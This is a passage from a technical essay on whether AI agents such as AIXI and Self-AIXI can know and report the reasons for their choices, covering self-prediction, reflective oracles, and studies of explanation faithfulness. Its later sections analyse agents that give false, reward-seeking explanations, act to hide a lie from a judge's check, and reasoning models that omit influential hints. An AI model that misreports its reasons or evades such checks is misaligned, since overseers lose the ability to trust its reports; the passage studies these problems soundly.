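AIXI picks its words with the same mixture it uses to pick doors, so its words and actions appear to share a cause. This might seem to supply the missing route from its reasoning to its words.

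Suppose a listener asks the two-door agent "does the lamp mark the better door?" and rewards it for a correct answer. The agent's answer depends on the same weight as its choice of door. With a lamp weight of 0.8, it says yes. After one disappointing outcome, the weight falls to a third and it says no.

But the answer is about the lamp, not the agent. Byrne describes this method for reporting beliefs, and here it can go wrong even while the beliefs stay the same. The agent opens the lit door whenever the weight is above 3/7, but it says that the lamp marks the better door only when the weight is above 1/2. At a weight of 0.45, it tells the listener that the lamp does not mark the better door, and then opens the lit door.

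The agent can doubt the lamp hypothesis and still be right to choose the lit door. The hypothesis is probably false, but if it is true, the lit door is better by 0.8, and if it is false, the other door is better by only 0.6. To explain its choice, the agent would have to say something like "I doubted the lamp, but I had more to gain by trusting it." That describes how the agent weighed its options, and AIXI has no data on that. It can state beliefs about the world that depend on its weights, but it cannot work out from those beliefs how the weights led to the choice.

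### Feeding the numbers back

A designer could supply the data by including, say, "left 0.76, right 0.24" with the reward in the agent's next percept after each choice. The numbers would enter the history, and the loudspeaker could repeat them later. Such a report can be grounded, because the 0.76 that led the agent to choose left also caused the words, and it does not depend on the agent watching its own behaviour. This is consistent with the premise that a grounded report needs a route, because the designer has built one.

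The agent would know less than it seems to. It receives the readings like those of a thermometer and has to learn what they mean from how they correlate with everything else. It can easily confuse cause and effect. The numbers come first and determine the choice, but because the agent always opens the door with the higher number, a hypothesis on which opening a door *makes* its number the higher one also fits every reading. AIXI's hypotheses map actions to percepts, and the agent never opens the door with the lower number, so it never sees the evidence that would refute the mistake unless someone overrides its choices. It could report the correct numbers and still believe that its choice had produced them.

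This agent still has the form of AIXI, because Hutter's expression puts no limit on what a percept may contain, and the agent weighs programs and maximises expected reward exactly as before. But the theory no longer gives assurance that the agent will work well. Leike and Hutter note that agents like AIXI typically work well only if the true environment is among their hypotheses. An environment that displays AIXI's exact values is not among them, because no program can compute those values. A working approximation would have a milder version of the same problem, since predicting its own readings exactly could take about as much computing as producing them.

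Wyeth suggests going further and giving an approximation of AIXI a "mental workspace". An inner agent would choose which thoughts an outer layer runs and observe their results along with its ordinary percepts. He proposes this for situations where others can inspect an agent's thinking, such as when a doctor will treat a patient only if a brain scan shows the right thing. Thoughts would then be actions with observable results, so the agent could truthfully report that it had imagined both doors and liked the left one better. The inner agent still could not observe why it chose those thoughts. Wyeth concedes that stopping at one level is a little inelegant, but expects thinking about thinking to stop being useful soon after the first level.

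### Why AIXI is not among its own hypotheses

AIXI considers every environment that a program could generate, but it is not itself a program. A proof by contradiction shows that no program can even predict its actions.

Suppose a program $P$ correctly predicted every action AIXI would ever take. Someone could then write an environment program that runs $P$ at each step and gives a reward of 1 if the agent does something other than what $P$ predicted, and 0 otherwise. AIXI's list of environments includes every program, so it includes this one. If $P$ is right, AIXI never receives a reward in this environment. AIXI's estimate of its future reward converges to the true value, so the estimate approaches 0.

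Meanwhile, the hypothesis that describes this environment has predicted every percept correctly, so its weight has never fallen. Under that hypothesis, an agent that always contradicted $P$ would earn 1 at every step. The expected return from contradicting $P$ is therefore at least the hypothesis's weight, which is a fixed positive number. AIXI takes the option with the highest expected return, so it eventually contradicts $P$, which shows that $P$ was wrong.

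The proof assumes that AIXI has no fixed lifetime. If it has one, only finitely many histories matter, and Leike and Hutter point out that a finite table could then list the right action for each. A program could contain that table, but the table would list AIXI's actions without any of the reasoning, and no single program could produce the table for every lifetime.

Much simpler agents can also have a best strategy that falls outside the set of strategies they consider possible for others. Leike and colleagues give the example of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player assumes that the other will cooperate until some fixed round, or until someone defects, and will defect from then on. The best reply to such an opponent is a strategy of the same kind, so the players' assumptions about each other can be true.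 If they also allow for an opponent who copies their last move, the best reply is no longer among the strategies they consider possible.

AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI, is also not among the programs it considers. It considers only programs up to a certain length that run within a certain time. There are about two million programs of up to 20 bits, so if AIXItl has to try them all, it runs for far longer than the limit for any one program.

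Xia answers in the dialogue that a small program can hold generalisations about a larger one, just as a brain can think about a galaxy, and that mathematicians reason about uncomputable things all the time. This is a good answer because AIXI's absence from the list rules out perfect self-prediction, which an explanation rarely needs. Someone can correctly say they chose a flat for its light without being able to predict everything they will do.

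An agent can be among its own hypotheses and still learn nothing about how it chooses its actions. Leike and colleagues built a class of environments that can contain agents as powerful as the learner, but the learner's actions are still only inputs. Their construction uses a "reflective oracle", an idealised device that answers questions about programs which may themselves consult it. To model its own actions, an agent needs a further change, such as the one *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) makes in its agent Self-AIXI.

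### A program can have its own source code

None of this means that self-description is impossible. The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a program can obtain its own complete text. In one form, his recursion theorem states that for any computable procedure $g$ with two inputs there is a program $e$ such that, for every input $y$,

$$\varphi_e(y) = g(e, y)$$

Here $\varphi_e(y)$ is the output of program $e$ on input $y$. The procedure $g$ can do anything with the text it receives, such as count its letters, search it or run it. The theorem guarantees that some program applies $g$ to its own text.

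A program can reconstruct its own full text without containing an endless series of nested copies of itself. It stores part of the text and uses it twice, as this English sentence does: *Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*. Anyone who obeys it writes out the entire sentence. Similarly, the program holds some instructions and a quoted copy of them. It combines the two to recover its full text, which it can then use like any other data.

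The theorem covers AIXItl and the other approximations. It does not cover AIXI, which, as Wyeth points out, has no code.

Even a program that has its own code needs more than the code to explain a choice. The two-door agent has the same code before and after its first disappointment, yet it opens the left door in one case and the right door in the other. Its choice of the left door depended on both the code and its state at the time, which was a weight of 0.8 and a lamp on the left. An agent with its code and its full history could recover that state by rerunning the decision and reading off the values along the way.

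An agent can rerun a decision after making it, but the rerun takes about as long as the original and requires any random numbers the agent used. The approximation that learned to play Tiger, for example, sampled simulated futures for each decision, and a different sample might have led to a different action. However, an agent that must decide within a time limit cannot begin by simulating its entire decision. The simulated agent would begin the same way, and the process would never reach a choice of action. If the decision takes $T$ steps and includes a complete simulation of itself plus at least one further step, then $T \geq T + 1$, which is impossible.

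Some agents can predict themselves with a shortcut. For example, an agent that always opens the lit door can predict its choice by looking at the lamp. But no shortcut works for every agent, because an agent could apply any prediction method to itself and then open the other door. If the method finishes before the agent acts, its prediction is wrong. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) notes that arguments of this kind normally rule out algorithms that predict their own behaviour. A reflective oracle avoids the problem by answering at random when a program is designed to do the opposite of what the oracle predicts.

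An agent can therefore explain itself more easily after acting than before, if it has kept a record. It still has to turn the rerun into an explanation that a listener can use.

### Is there a short reason to report?

The rerun of a decision gives a list of weights and values. Whether the list contains a short reason depends on how the decision came about. For each hypothesis $i$, let $w_i$ be its weight and $d_i$ the amount by which it values the left door above the right. Then

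$$Q(\text{left}) - Q(\text{right}) = \sum_i w_i\, d_i$$

In the two-door example, the lamp hypothesis contributes $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$ and its rival contributes $0.2 \times (-0.6) = -0.12$, for a total of 0.52 in favour of the left door. Without the lamp hypothesis, the agent would have opened the right door, so "because it was lit" identifies what decided the agent's choice.

Now suppose the agent has 10,000 hypotheses with equal weights of 0.0001, each concerning a different cue, such as a scratch on the wood, the time of day or the order of earlier rewards. Of these, 5,200 favour the left door by 0.1 and 4,800 favour the right by the same amount, so the left door comes out ahead by 0.004. No single hypothesis made the difference, since the agent could lose any 399 of those favouring the left and still open the left door. An explanation that cited the scratch would name a cue that did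 count in favour of the left, but the agent would have made the same choice without it.

A decision has a short reason when the programs that determine it share something a listener can understand, however many there are. If the 5,200 hypotheses were all variants of "the lit door usually gives a reward", the lamp would again be a good short reason. AIXI always spreads its weight over infinitely many programs, because any rule can be rewritten as a longer program in infinitely many ways, but many of these programs agree with one another. Nobody has shown how often the full AIXI's decisions have a short reason.

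The hypothesis with the most weight may not be the reason for a choice either. If a hypothesis with a weight of 0.99 rates both doors equally, a hypothesis with the remaining 0.01 decides the choice alone. Christiano's physics-only model is an extreme case. An agent that explained its choice by naming its highest-weighted hypothesis would often name an irrelevant one, so it has to select hypotheses by their contribution, $w_i d_i$.

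Even a good summary leaves out how easily the agent would have chosen otherwise. Suppose one agent has a lamp weight of 0.8, and another has a weight of 0.95 because it has already found a reward behind the lit door. Both open the lit door, and both can truly say "because it was lit". If they then find nothing behind it, the first agent's weight falls to a third and it switches doors, while the second agent's falls only to about 0.7 and it keeps following the lamp. Someone who heard only the summaries could not have predicted this difference.

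The agent with 10,000 hypotheses loses more information when it gives a short explanation. "Many small signs pointed slightly to the left" would be true, but it leaves out which signs they were and which changes would have sent the agent to the right. The full list would include both, but it would be 10,000 lines long.

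## Agents that learn to predict themselves

AIXI learns nothing about itself from its own actions, because its definition treats them only as inputs. Catt and colleagues defined Self-AIXI, an agent that learns from its past actions to predict what it will do next and uses those predictions when it chooses an action.

Researchers designed self-predicting agents to make planning more efficient. AIXI searches through every possible future before each action and then discards the search. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero and MuZero waste less computation because they train a network to predict the moves their search picked, so later searches start from better guesses. Catt and colleagues took the idea further with an agent that searches only one step ahead and relies on self-prediction for the rest.

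### How Self-AIXI chooses

Self-AIXI has the same mixture over environments as AIXI, $\xi$, and adds a mixture over policies, $\zeta$. Each policy in $\zeta$ is a hypothesis about the rule the agent itself follows. After the agent takes an action $a$, the weight $\omega_\pi$ of each policy $\pi$ changes in the same way as the weights on environments:

$$\omega_\pi \leftarrow \omega_\pi\,\frac{\pi(a)}{\zeta(a)}$$

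Here $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the policy gave to the action, and $\zeta(a)$ is the weighted average of that probability over all the policies. The agent then chooses its next action by

$$a_t = \arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

This is the action with the highest expected return if the agent takes it now and afterwards behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. AIXI's expression has a $\max$ at every future step, whereas Self-AIXI's has only one, at the present step, and uses predictions of the agent's own behaviour for the later steps.

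Suppose the two-door agent plays two rounds with the lamp on the left and a lamp weight of 0.8. It gives equal weight to two hypotheses about itself: that it opens the left door both times, and that it switches to the right door if it finds nothing behind the left. Opening left first is worth 1.52 if it stays and 1.552 if it switches, so it values the left door at 1.536. It opens the left door, finds nothing and switches to the right, which rules out the first hypothesis. If the game restarts with the weights on the environments reset, the agent has learned from its own past actions that it switches, so it values the left door at 1.552, the same value AIXI computes by searching ahead.

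### Does it become as good as AIXI?

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected return approaches AIXI's over time, under two assumptions. One is that the agent's own policy is among the policies in $\zeta$, since otherwise the agent might never learn to predict itself. They leave it to later work to find an interesting class of policies that meets this condition.

Catt and colleagues also assume that the agent is "sensible off-policy". Roughly, this means that if the agent took an action it would not normally take, it would not end up much further from the best possible behaviour than it does on its usual path. They conjecture that this holds except in exotic cases. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) objects that this practically assumes the conclusion, and gives a counterexample that is not very exotic: an agent on an island wants to reach another island and swims well,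 but once in the water it could also choose to sink.

Suppose reaching the other island is worth 1, staying put 0.5 and drowning 0. If the agent's self-model gives only a 40 per cent chance that it would swim after jumping, it values jumping at 0.4 and stays put. Once in the water it would certainly swim, because it would be choosing between 1 and 0. But it never jumps, so it never gets the evidence that would correct its self-model. AIXI would jump, because it plans the jump and the swim together.

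This agent could correctly predict that it will stay on the island every day for the rest of its life, yet be wrong about what it would do in the water. It could truthfully say "I stayed because I expected to sink", since that expectation lowered the value of jumping, but "I stayed because I would have sunk" would be false. When an agent chooses by predicting its own actions, some of its reasons are beliefs about itself, and these can be as mistaken as its beliefs about its environment.

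Wyeth tried to replace the assumption with a simpler one, that the agent is confident it will keep choosing the same way. He has since marked the proof as broken, because such an agent can still undervalue actions it does not normally take.

Catt and colleagues also ran a small experiment, using the program that Veness and colleagues had built to approximate AIXI. The program evaluates an action by simulating possible futures in which the agent's later actions are partly random. The self-predicting version replaces those random actions with predictions from the agent's own record. Each version played five of the original small games once, for 10,000 steps.

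| Game | Random later actions | Self-predicted later actions |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Three-card poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |

The figures are average rewards per step over the last 2,000 steps. Catt and colleagues count the first three games as improvements and the other two as ties. The experiment suggests that self-prediction can reduce the computation needed for planning, but one run per game is weak evidence. Both versions still searched many steps ahead, so the experiment did not test an agent that looks only one step ahead.

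### Putting actions and percepts in one model

Self-AIXI has separate mixtures over environments and policies. It updates the first on percepts and the second on actions, so it never treats its own behaviour as evidence about the world. Wyeth and Hutter studied a variant, joint AIXI, that has a single mixture over whole histories, so each hypothesis generates the agent's actions as well as its percepts.

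Joint AIXI can fail to learn a very simple environment. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1, and the reward always equals the action. AIXI's mixture learns this whatever the agent does, but Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some infinite sequences of actions, the joint mixture never becomes reliably sure of the next reward. Hypotheses in the joint mixture gain weight by predicting both actions and rewards, so one that predicts the actions well can gain weight even if it predicts the rewards poorly.

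The proof only covers the case where an adversary picks the actions, in a sequence that no program could generate. Joint AIXI picks its own actions and may never produce such a sequence, so nobody knows whether it would go wrong in practice. The mixture also leaves some probability unassigned, because some programs stop producing output. If the agent rescales its predictions at each step so that they add up to 1, it learns every deterministic environment, even when an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to environments that involve chance.

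### Reflective oracles

AIXI cannot predict its own behaviour, and Joint AIXI and Self-AIXI may be unable to predict theirs. Reflective oracles remove this difficulty, but nobody can build one exactly.

The oracle takes a program, an input and a number $p$. The program may consult the same oracle. The oracle answers yes if the program produces a certain output with probability greater than $p$, and no if the probability is less than $p$. If the two are equal, the oracle may answer at random.

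That last provision makes the oracle consistent. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether it will open the left door with probability greater than 1/2, and then does the opposite of the answer. Any fixed answer would be wrong, as it would be from an ordinary predictor. But if the oracle answers yes with probability 1/2, the program opens the left door with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle may give either answer.

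Wyeth and colleagues use such an oracle to build a class of policies that contains Self-AIXI. This meets the first of the two assumptions in the convergence proof. They also correct an error in the original formula for the agent's values, which left out what the action being considered would reveal about the agent's policy. They do not address the off-policy assumption, and note that nobody has shown that it holds for any combination of policies and environments.

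An agent with an oracle can find out how likely it is to open the left door by asking whether the probability is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so twenty questions narrow the probability to within about one part in a million. The agent needs only the text of its own program and never has to run it, so it can predict itself almost perfectly without going through the reasoning that leads to the choice, and the answers contain nothing about lamps.

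### Agents inside their own world

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) defines agents that predict percepts and their own actions together and can learn to predict themselves correctly. Each of an agent's hypotheses is a "universe" that describes both the agent and everything around it. The agent updates the weights of these hypotheses twice in each round, once when it acts and again when the percept arrives. If the true universe is among the hypotheses, the agent's predictions converge on the truth. The paper meets this condition with reflective oracles, and also with an alternative it introduces, a universal predictor that the programs it predicts can consult.

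Because one set of weights covers everything, the agent's own action can be evidence about the world. Suppose two copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma once. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that thinks its copy will match its choice with probability $p$ expects $3p$ from cooperating and $p + 5(1-p)$ from defecting, so it cooperates when $p$ is above 5/7. It cooperates because it believes the other player is similar enough to itself, a belief that an agent with separate mixtures could not have formed from its own actions.

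The difference between separate and joint mixtures may matter less than it seems. Wyeth points out that when every hypothesis can use a reflective oracle, the two kinds of mixture give any history the same probability to within a constant factor. An agent that starts with one view can approximately learn the other.

Self-prediction gives these agents a kind of self-knowledge that AIXI lacks. Wyeth describes a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI plans its actions but never predicts them, so it would keep going back into those rooms, planning each time to behave properly. A self-predicting agent can learn from the record of its actions that it misbehaves there, and stay out. But it could not learn from that record which bits had flipped.

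### Certain of the action, ignorant of the reason

Suppose that in every round so far the lamp has lit the left door and Self-AIXI has opened it. Two of the policies in its self-model are "open the lit door" and "open the left door". Both gave every one of its actions a probability of 1, so after $n$ rounds

$$\frac{\omega_{\text{lit}}}{\omega_{\text{left}}}\;(\text{after } n \text{ rounds}) = \frac{\omega_{\text{lit}}}{\omega_{\text{left}}}\;(\text{at the start}) \times \frac{1^n}{1^n}$$

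The odds between these two policies never change. If the two hold all the weight and the lamp is on the left again, the agent is certain that it will open the left door. If someone asks whether it follows the lamp or favours the left side, the only answer it can draw from its self-model is the odds it started with.

Those odds may even favour the wrong explanation. "Open the left door" does not require finding the lamp, so it could well be the shorter program. If it is two bits shorter and the weights favour simplicity as AIXI's do, the agent will still put the odds at four to one that it prefers the left side, even after a thousand rounds of following the lamp.

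After the lamp is moved, the right door is worth 0.88 and the left 0.12, given a lamp weight of 0.8 and counting each round separately. (If the left door had usually given the reward, the lamp weight would have risen by now and the gap would be wider.) The agent therefore opens the right door. "Open the left door" gave that action a probability of 0, so this round rules it out, which the previous thousand rounds could not do.

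The convergence theorems do not prevent this ignorance, because they concern the agent's predictions of what will actually happen. As long as the lamp stays where it is, both policies predict the same future. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes a model of an agent from a model of the joint process. The first covers how the agent would act on every possible sequence of observations, while the second covers only the interaction that the agent and its environment actually produce.

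In their example, the agent can either reset a hidden coin or leave it alone, and then it gets a noisy reading of the coin. A full model of this environment needs infinitely many states, because the agent could leave the coin alone any number of times and each new reading could change the probability of heads. But their controller never leaves the coin alone more than twice in a row, so a model of only the interaction that takes place needs finitely many states. A model can therefore predict everything that happens without predicting what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, which is what people usually want to know when they ask why.

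In Self-AIXI's definition, the weights in $\zeta$, like AIXI's weights on environments, depend only on the starting weights and the history. An observer who had both could therefore work out everything the self-model contains about the agent's policy, though Catt and colleagues do not state this inference. In this respect the agent resembles the people in Nisbett and Wilson's account, who work out their reasons as an outsider would.

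### But the agent also has its values

This might seem to ignore that Self-AIXI has the reason for its choice as well as a record of it. The agent has calculated 0.76 for the left door and 0.24 for the right, and those numbers come from the lamp hypothesis.

The numbers are in the agent, but they affect its self-model only through the action they lead to. Suppose another agent has the same starting weights on policies but opens the left door because it believes that door gives the most reward wherever the lamp is. As long as the lamp stays on the left, the two agents act alike and have identical self-models, although their reasons differ. A report drawn from the self-model would be the same for both agents, so it could be right about only one of them.

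A better form of the objection is that the self-model may contain the agent's real reasoning. Catt and colleagues note that a mixture over all computable policies can represent how the agent evaluates and improves its own policy. One hypothesis in $\zeta$ could then amount to the claim that the agent works out the value of each door and opens the better one. An agent that put nearly all its weight on this hypothesis would correctly predict that it would follow the lamp to the right. But that weight would still come from the starting weights and the history, and a rival policy that had predicted the same actions would keep its share of the weight.

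The agent could do better by running the method it uses to choose actions on an imagined round with the lamp on the right. It would get 0.88 and 0.12 and could answer the question without waiting for anyone to move the lamp. Self-AIXI's definition includes no such step. A designer could add one, but the agent would then derive its answer from its values without using its self-model.

Catt and colleagues suggest that a separate self-model makes an agent easier to interpret, because engineers can analyse the self-model on its own. It would show them what the agent expects to do, but to find out why the agent opens the left door, they would have to look at the mixture over environments or move the lamp.

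### Rewarding an agent for what it would do

An agent's ordinary record contains only what it did. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, propose environments that also respond to what the agent would have done. Such an environment can run a copy of the agent in an imaginary situation and base the real agent's reward on the result. They argue that an agent needs to reflect on itself to do well across many environments of this kind, and define a score:

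$$\Upsilon_{ext}(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ collects in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program for that environment, so simpler environments get more weight.

In one example, a button appears on a quarter of the turns. The agent gains 1 for pushing it and loses 1 for leaving it alone. On the other turns, the agent's action doesn't affect its reward. Instead, the environment runs a copy of the agent to check whether it would push a button if there were one. The agent loses 1 if it would and gains 1 if it would not. Always pushing therefore averages −0.5 per turn and never pushing averages +0.5, although pushing brings an immediate gain whenever the button is there. Four standard learning programs averaged between −0.24 and −0.50 over 100,000 steps.

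Other environments reward an agent for acting as it would if all its past rewards had been zero, or if it learned half as fast. Doing well at the second task seems to require information about the agent's internal workings as well as its behaviour.

In a single environment, an agent with no model of itself could earn the full +0.5 just by following the rule "never push a button". Averaging over many environments is meant to rule out such luck, but Alexander and colleagues found another way to raise scores in their experiments. They added what they call a reality check to two standard learning algorithms. The modified agent examines its history, and if it finds an action it would not have taken, it repeats its first action from then on. This never happens in reality, so in ordinary environments the modified agent behaves exactly like the original.

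When an environment tests what the agent would have done with no rewards, the copy of the agent in that imaginary history soon meets an action it would not have taken, and freezes. The real agent then only has to learn to repeat its first action. Alexander and colleagues combined two of their environments with a pole-balancing task, and the reality check clearly improved the results of both algorithms in each environment.

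Alexander and colleagues regard looking back and checking one's own actions as inherently self-reflective. This is partly right, since the check compares the record with the agent's own policy. But the check raises the score by making the agent's imaginary behaviour simpler, and it does not make the agent better at explaining why it acts as it does. Whether the check raises the overall score also depends on the programming language used to measure $K(\mu)$, and they concede that one could contrive a language in which it lowers the score.

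One environment in their collection comes closer to testing self-reports. The agent sees statements such as "If this observation were 0, you would take action 1" and earns a reward for judging correctly whether they are true. For the two-door agent, a statement might be "If the lamp were on the right, you would open the left door." While the lamp stays on the left, Self-AIXI's record cannot show whether this is true, but the rewards for right and wrong answers could. An agent might therefore learn to answer accurately from this feedback alone, as an outsider could. An experimenter could test whether the agent's answers depend on its values by changing the lamp weight from 0.8 to 0.3 and asking again before giving more feedback.

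## When explanations are chosen for reward

Suppose an engineer gives the two-door agent a channel from its weights to its loudspeaker, and the words to describe what it finds there. The agent may still give a false explanation, because it chooses its words the same way it chooses doors, by expected reward.

Suppose someone asks the agent why it opened the lit left door, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if a judge approves of its answer and 0 otherwise. The judge approves of the true answer, "because it was lit", with probability 0.6, and of a false answer, "I had a feeling about the left", with probability 0.9. The agent gives the false answer because its expected reward is higher.

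This calculation doesn't depend on whether the agent knows its reasons. An agent that cannot read its own weights would give the same answer, because it only needs to have learned what the judge likes. An agent that says it had a feeling is being dishonest if it can read its weights. If it cannot, the problem is lack of access, and it couldn't give a grounded explanation even to a judge who rewarded one.

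An agent that misreports its reasons and an agent that has no access to them can give the same explanation. One way to tell them apart is to reward true explanations and then change the agent's reasons. An agent with access changes its explanation at once, while an agent without access keeps citing the lamp until it loses reward for doing so.

### What a check is worth

The judge can test some answers by moving the lamp to the right and watching which door the agent opens. "Because it was lit" predicts the right door, and "I had a feeling about the left" predicts the left one. Suppose the judge does this with probability $p$, and a report that fails the test costs the agent 3. The two answers are then worth:

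- the true reason: $0.6$
- the false reason: $0.9 - 3p$

The true answer earns a higher average reward once $p$ exceeds 0.1, so the judge needs to check only slightly more than one answer in ten. A smaller penalty requires more checking, and if the penalty is below 0.3, the false answer earns more even when the judge checks every time.

The calculation assumes that the judge can check the report. A report like "I weighed everything carefully" predicts nothing about either door, so moving the lamp cannot refute it. If the judge likes that answer as much as the one about a feeling, the agent can collect the reward of 0.9 without risk.

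It also assumes that the penalty always falls on false reports and never on true ones. If a check penalises a false report with probability $d$ and a true one with probability $f$, truth pays only when

$$p\,(d-f) > 0.1$$

With $d = 0.5$ and $f = 0.2$, the judge has to check more than a third of all answers.

The judge's check can easily go wrong. If the agent found nothing behind the left door, then by the time the judge moves the lamp, the agent has already learned not to rely on it. The agent therefore opens the left door again, and the check penalises the true explanation and confirms the false one.

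An agent that plans ahead could also cheat. Suppose it has falsely said that it had a feeling about the left, and it knows that the next round is a test. The right door is worth 0.88 and the left 0.12, but opening the right door would expose the lie and bring a penalty of 3. The agent therefore opens the left door, giving up 0.76 to hide the lie. Lying is then worth $0.9 - 0.76p$, and telling the truth is better only when $p$ exceeds about 0.39. The judge can avoid both problems by saving a copy of the agent just before its original choice and moving the lamp for the copy, which has not seen the outcome or reported anything.

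Researchers have begun to train language models with checks of this kind. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes editing a prompt to see which factors change the model's decision, then rewarding the model for mentioning those factors and leaving out the others. *Self-CTRL* (2026) compares a model's general statements, such as how it handles requests that involve discrimination, with what it does when given such a request. These methods reward accurate reports, whether or not the reports are grounded. A model could also pass by changing its behaviour to fit its words.

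### Eliciting latent knowledge

For many questions, nobody can run an experiment to check a model's answer. Developers can train the model on answers that people can judge and hope that it stays honest on the rest. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this hope may fail.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each sequence of actions, and it carries out the sequence whose predicted pictures people like best. Some sequences would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the pictures would still look fine. If the system predicts those pictures because it has worked out that someone will tamper with the camera, it has information that its owners lack. The problem is how to train it to report that information.

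An obvious method is to train a "reporter" to answer questions using the system's internal states, starting with simple cases where people are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would get every one of these cases right. The "direct translator" puts what the system has worked out into human terms. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after seeing the same video and actions. Their answers differ only when a person would be fooled, and the training data contain no such cases, so feedback on the answers can't favor either reporter. If people mislabel even a few cases, the simulator scores higher because it copies their mistakes.

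Christiano and colleagues limited their problem to facts about the outside world, but it also arises for an agent's reasons. Suppose people rate the two-door agent's explanations by how believable they are. When the lamp decides the choice, a translator and a simulator both give the explanation "because it was lit". When 10,000 small cues decide it and the chosen door happens to be lit, a person would still credit the lamp, so the simulator would give the same explanation as before. Reasons are in one respect harder to check than the diamond, because people can sometimes look inside the vault but never see a reason directly. Without interventions, their ratings of the agent's explanations always rest on a guess.

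Better training cases do not remove the difficulty. A person could tamper with the camera in a way that fools other people and then label the case correctly, but a reporter that simulates an unusually thorough observer would still pass. If AI assistants taught people more about the world, the reporter could simulate the best-informed person the assistants could produce. It would then give wrong answers only where the system understands something that such a person does not. Christiano and colleagues conclude that developers need some basis for favouring the translator other than its answers on the training data.

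One proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* is to reward reporters whose answers are more sensitive to the system's internal state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among answers a person would find plausible, so its answers depend on the state without describing it.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formalized the argument as theorems. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if the agent considers it the most probable answer. In suitable environments, a capable enough agent is honest exactly when it is truthful, so rewarding correct answers can encourage honesty. But if the person or program evaluating the answers makes mistakes that an agent can learn, every agent that performs as well as possible in training imitates the evaluator.

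Their main theorem covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method does not distinguish between agents that perform equally well, it may produce an honest agent or one that imitates the evaluator. Feedback on behaviour therefore cannot guarantee honesty. The theorem does not show how often training goes wrong, and it does not rule out methods that select agents by their internal workings. It also covers only questions about the value of some variable, such as "How much weight did you give the lamp?", and not questions such as "Why did you open the left door?"

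### What language models leave out

Developers often tune language models with a reward model, a separate model that scores answers roughly as people would. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) tested whether such scores favour concealment. They gave a language model algebra problems and a "math book" that included the solution, and told it not to use the book's solutions. Replacing the solution with one to an unrelated problem cut the model's accuracy by 18.1 percentage points, so the model was using the book. The share of answers in which the model admitted using it differed by only 1.6 points between the two conditions.

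Ferreira and colleagues then had the model write 16 answers to each problem and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Accuracy rose from 75.2 to 93.6 per cent, while admissions fell from 2.7 to 1.7 per cent. Some of the gain may have come from choosing answers with better mathematics, so this result alone does not show that the scores encouraged cheating. They also trained models on the reward models' preferences, using these problems and a test of gender stereotypes. In seven of eight comparisons, the model relied more on the forbidden information after training, without a matching rise in admissions. When they gave the reward model evidence of whether the forbidden information had affected the answer, misleading explanations became less common.

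A general-purpose judge can also prefer answers that don't mention the cue that influenced them. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) used GPT-4o as a stand-in for companies' private reward models, and GPT-4o preferred such answers in 63 to 71 per cent of comparisons, depending on which model wrote them.

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, which makes larger tests possible. The experimenter asks each question with and without a hint, then picks out the cases where the answer switched to the hinted one. If the written reasoning never mentions the hint, it has probably left out a cause of the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025 and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised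 the rate only modestly, and *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) reports that it rose no higher than 28 per cent. A model trained to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights are public, with 498 multiple-choice questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. A different method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models, gave 82.6 per cent overall. The two methods disagree most about particular hints:

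| Hint | Claude as judge | Keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

When Claude judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, the professor's opinion was among the hints that models acknowledged least. It was the hint they acknowledged most when a keyword search counted any mention of a professor. Claims about which influences models conceal therefore depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement.

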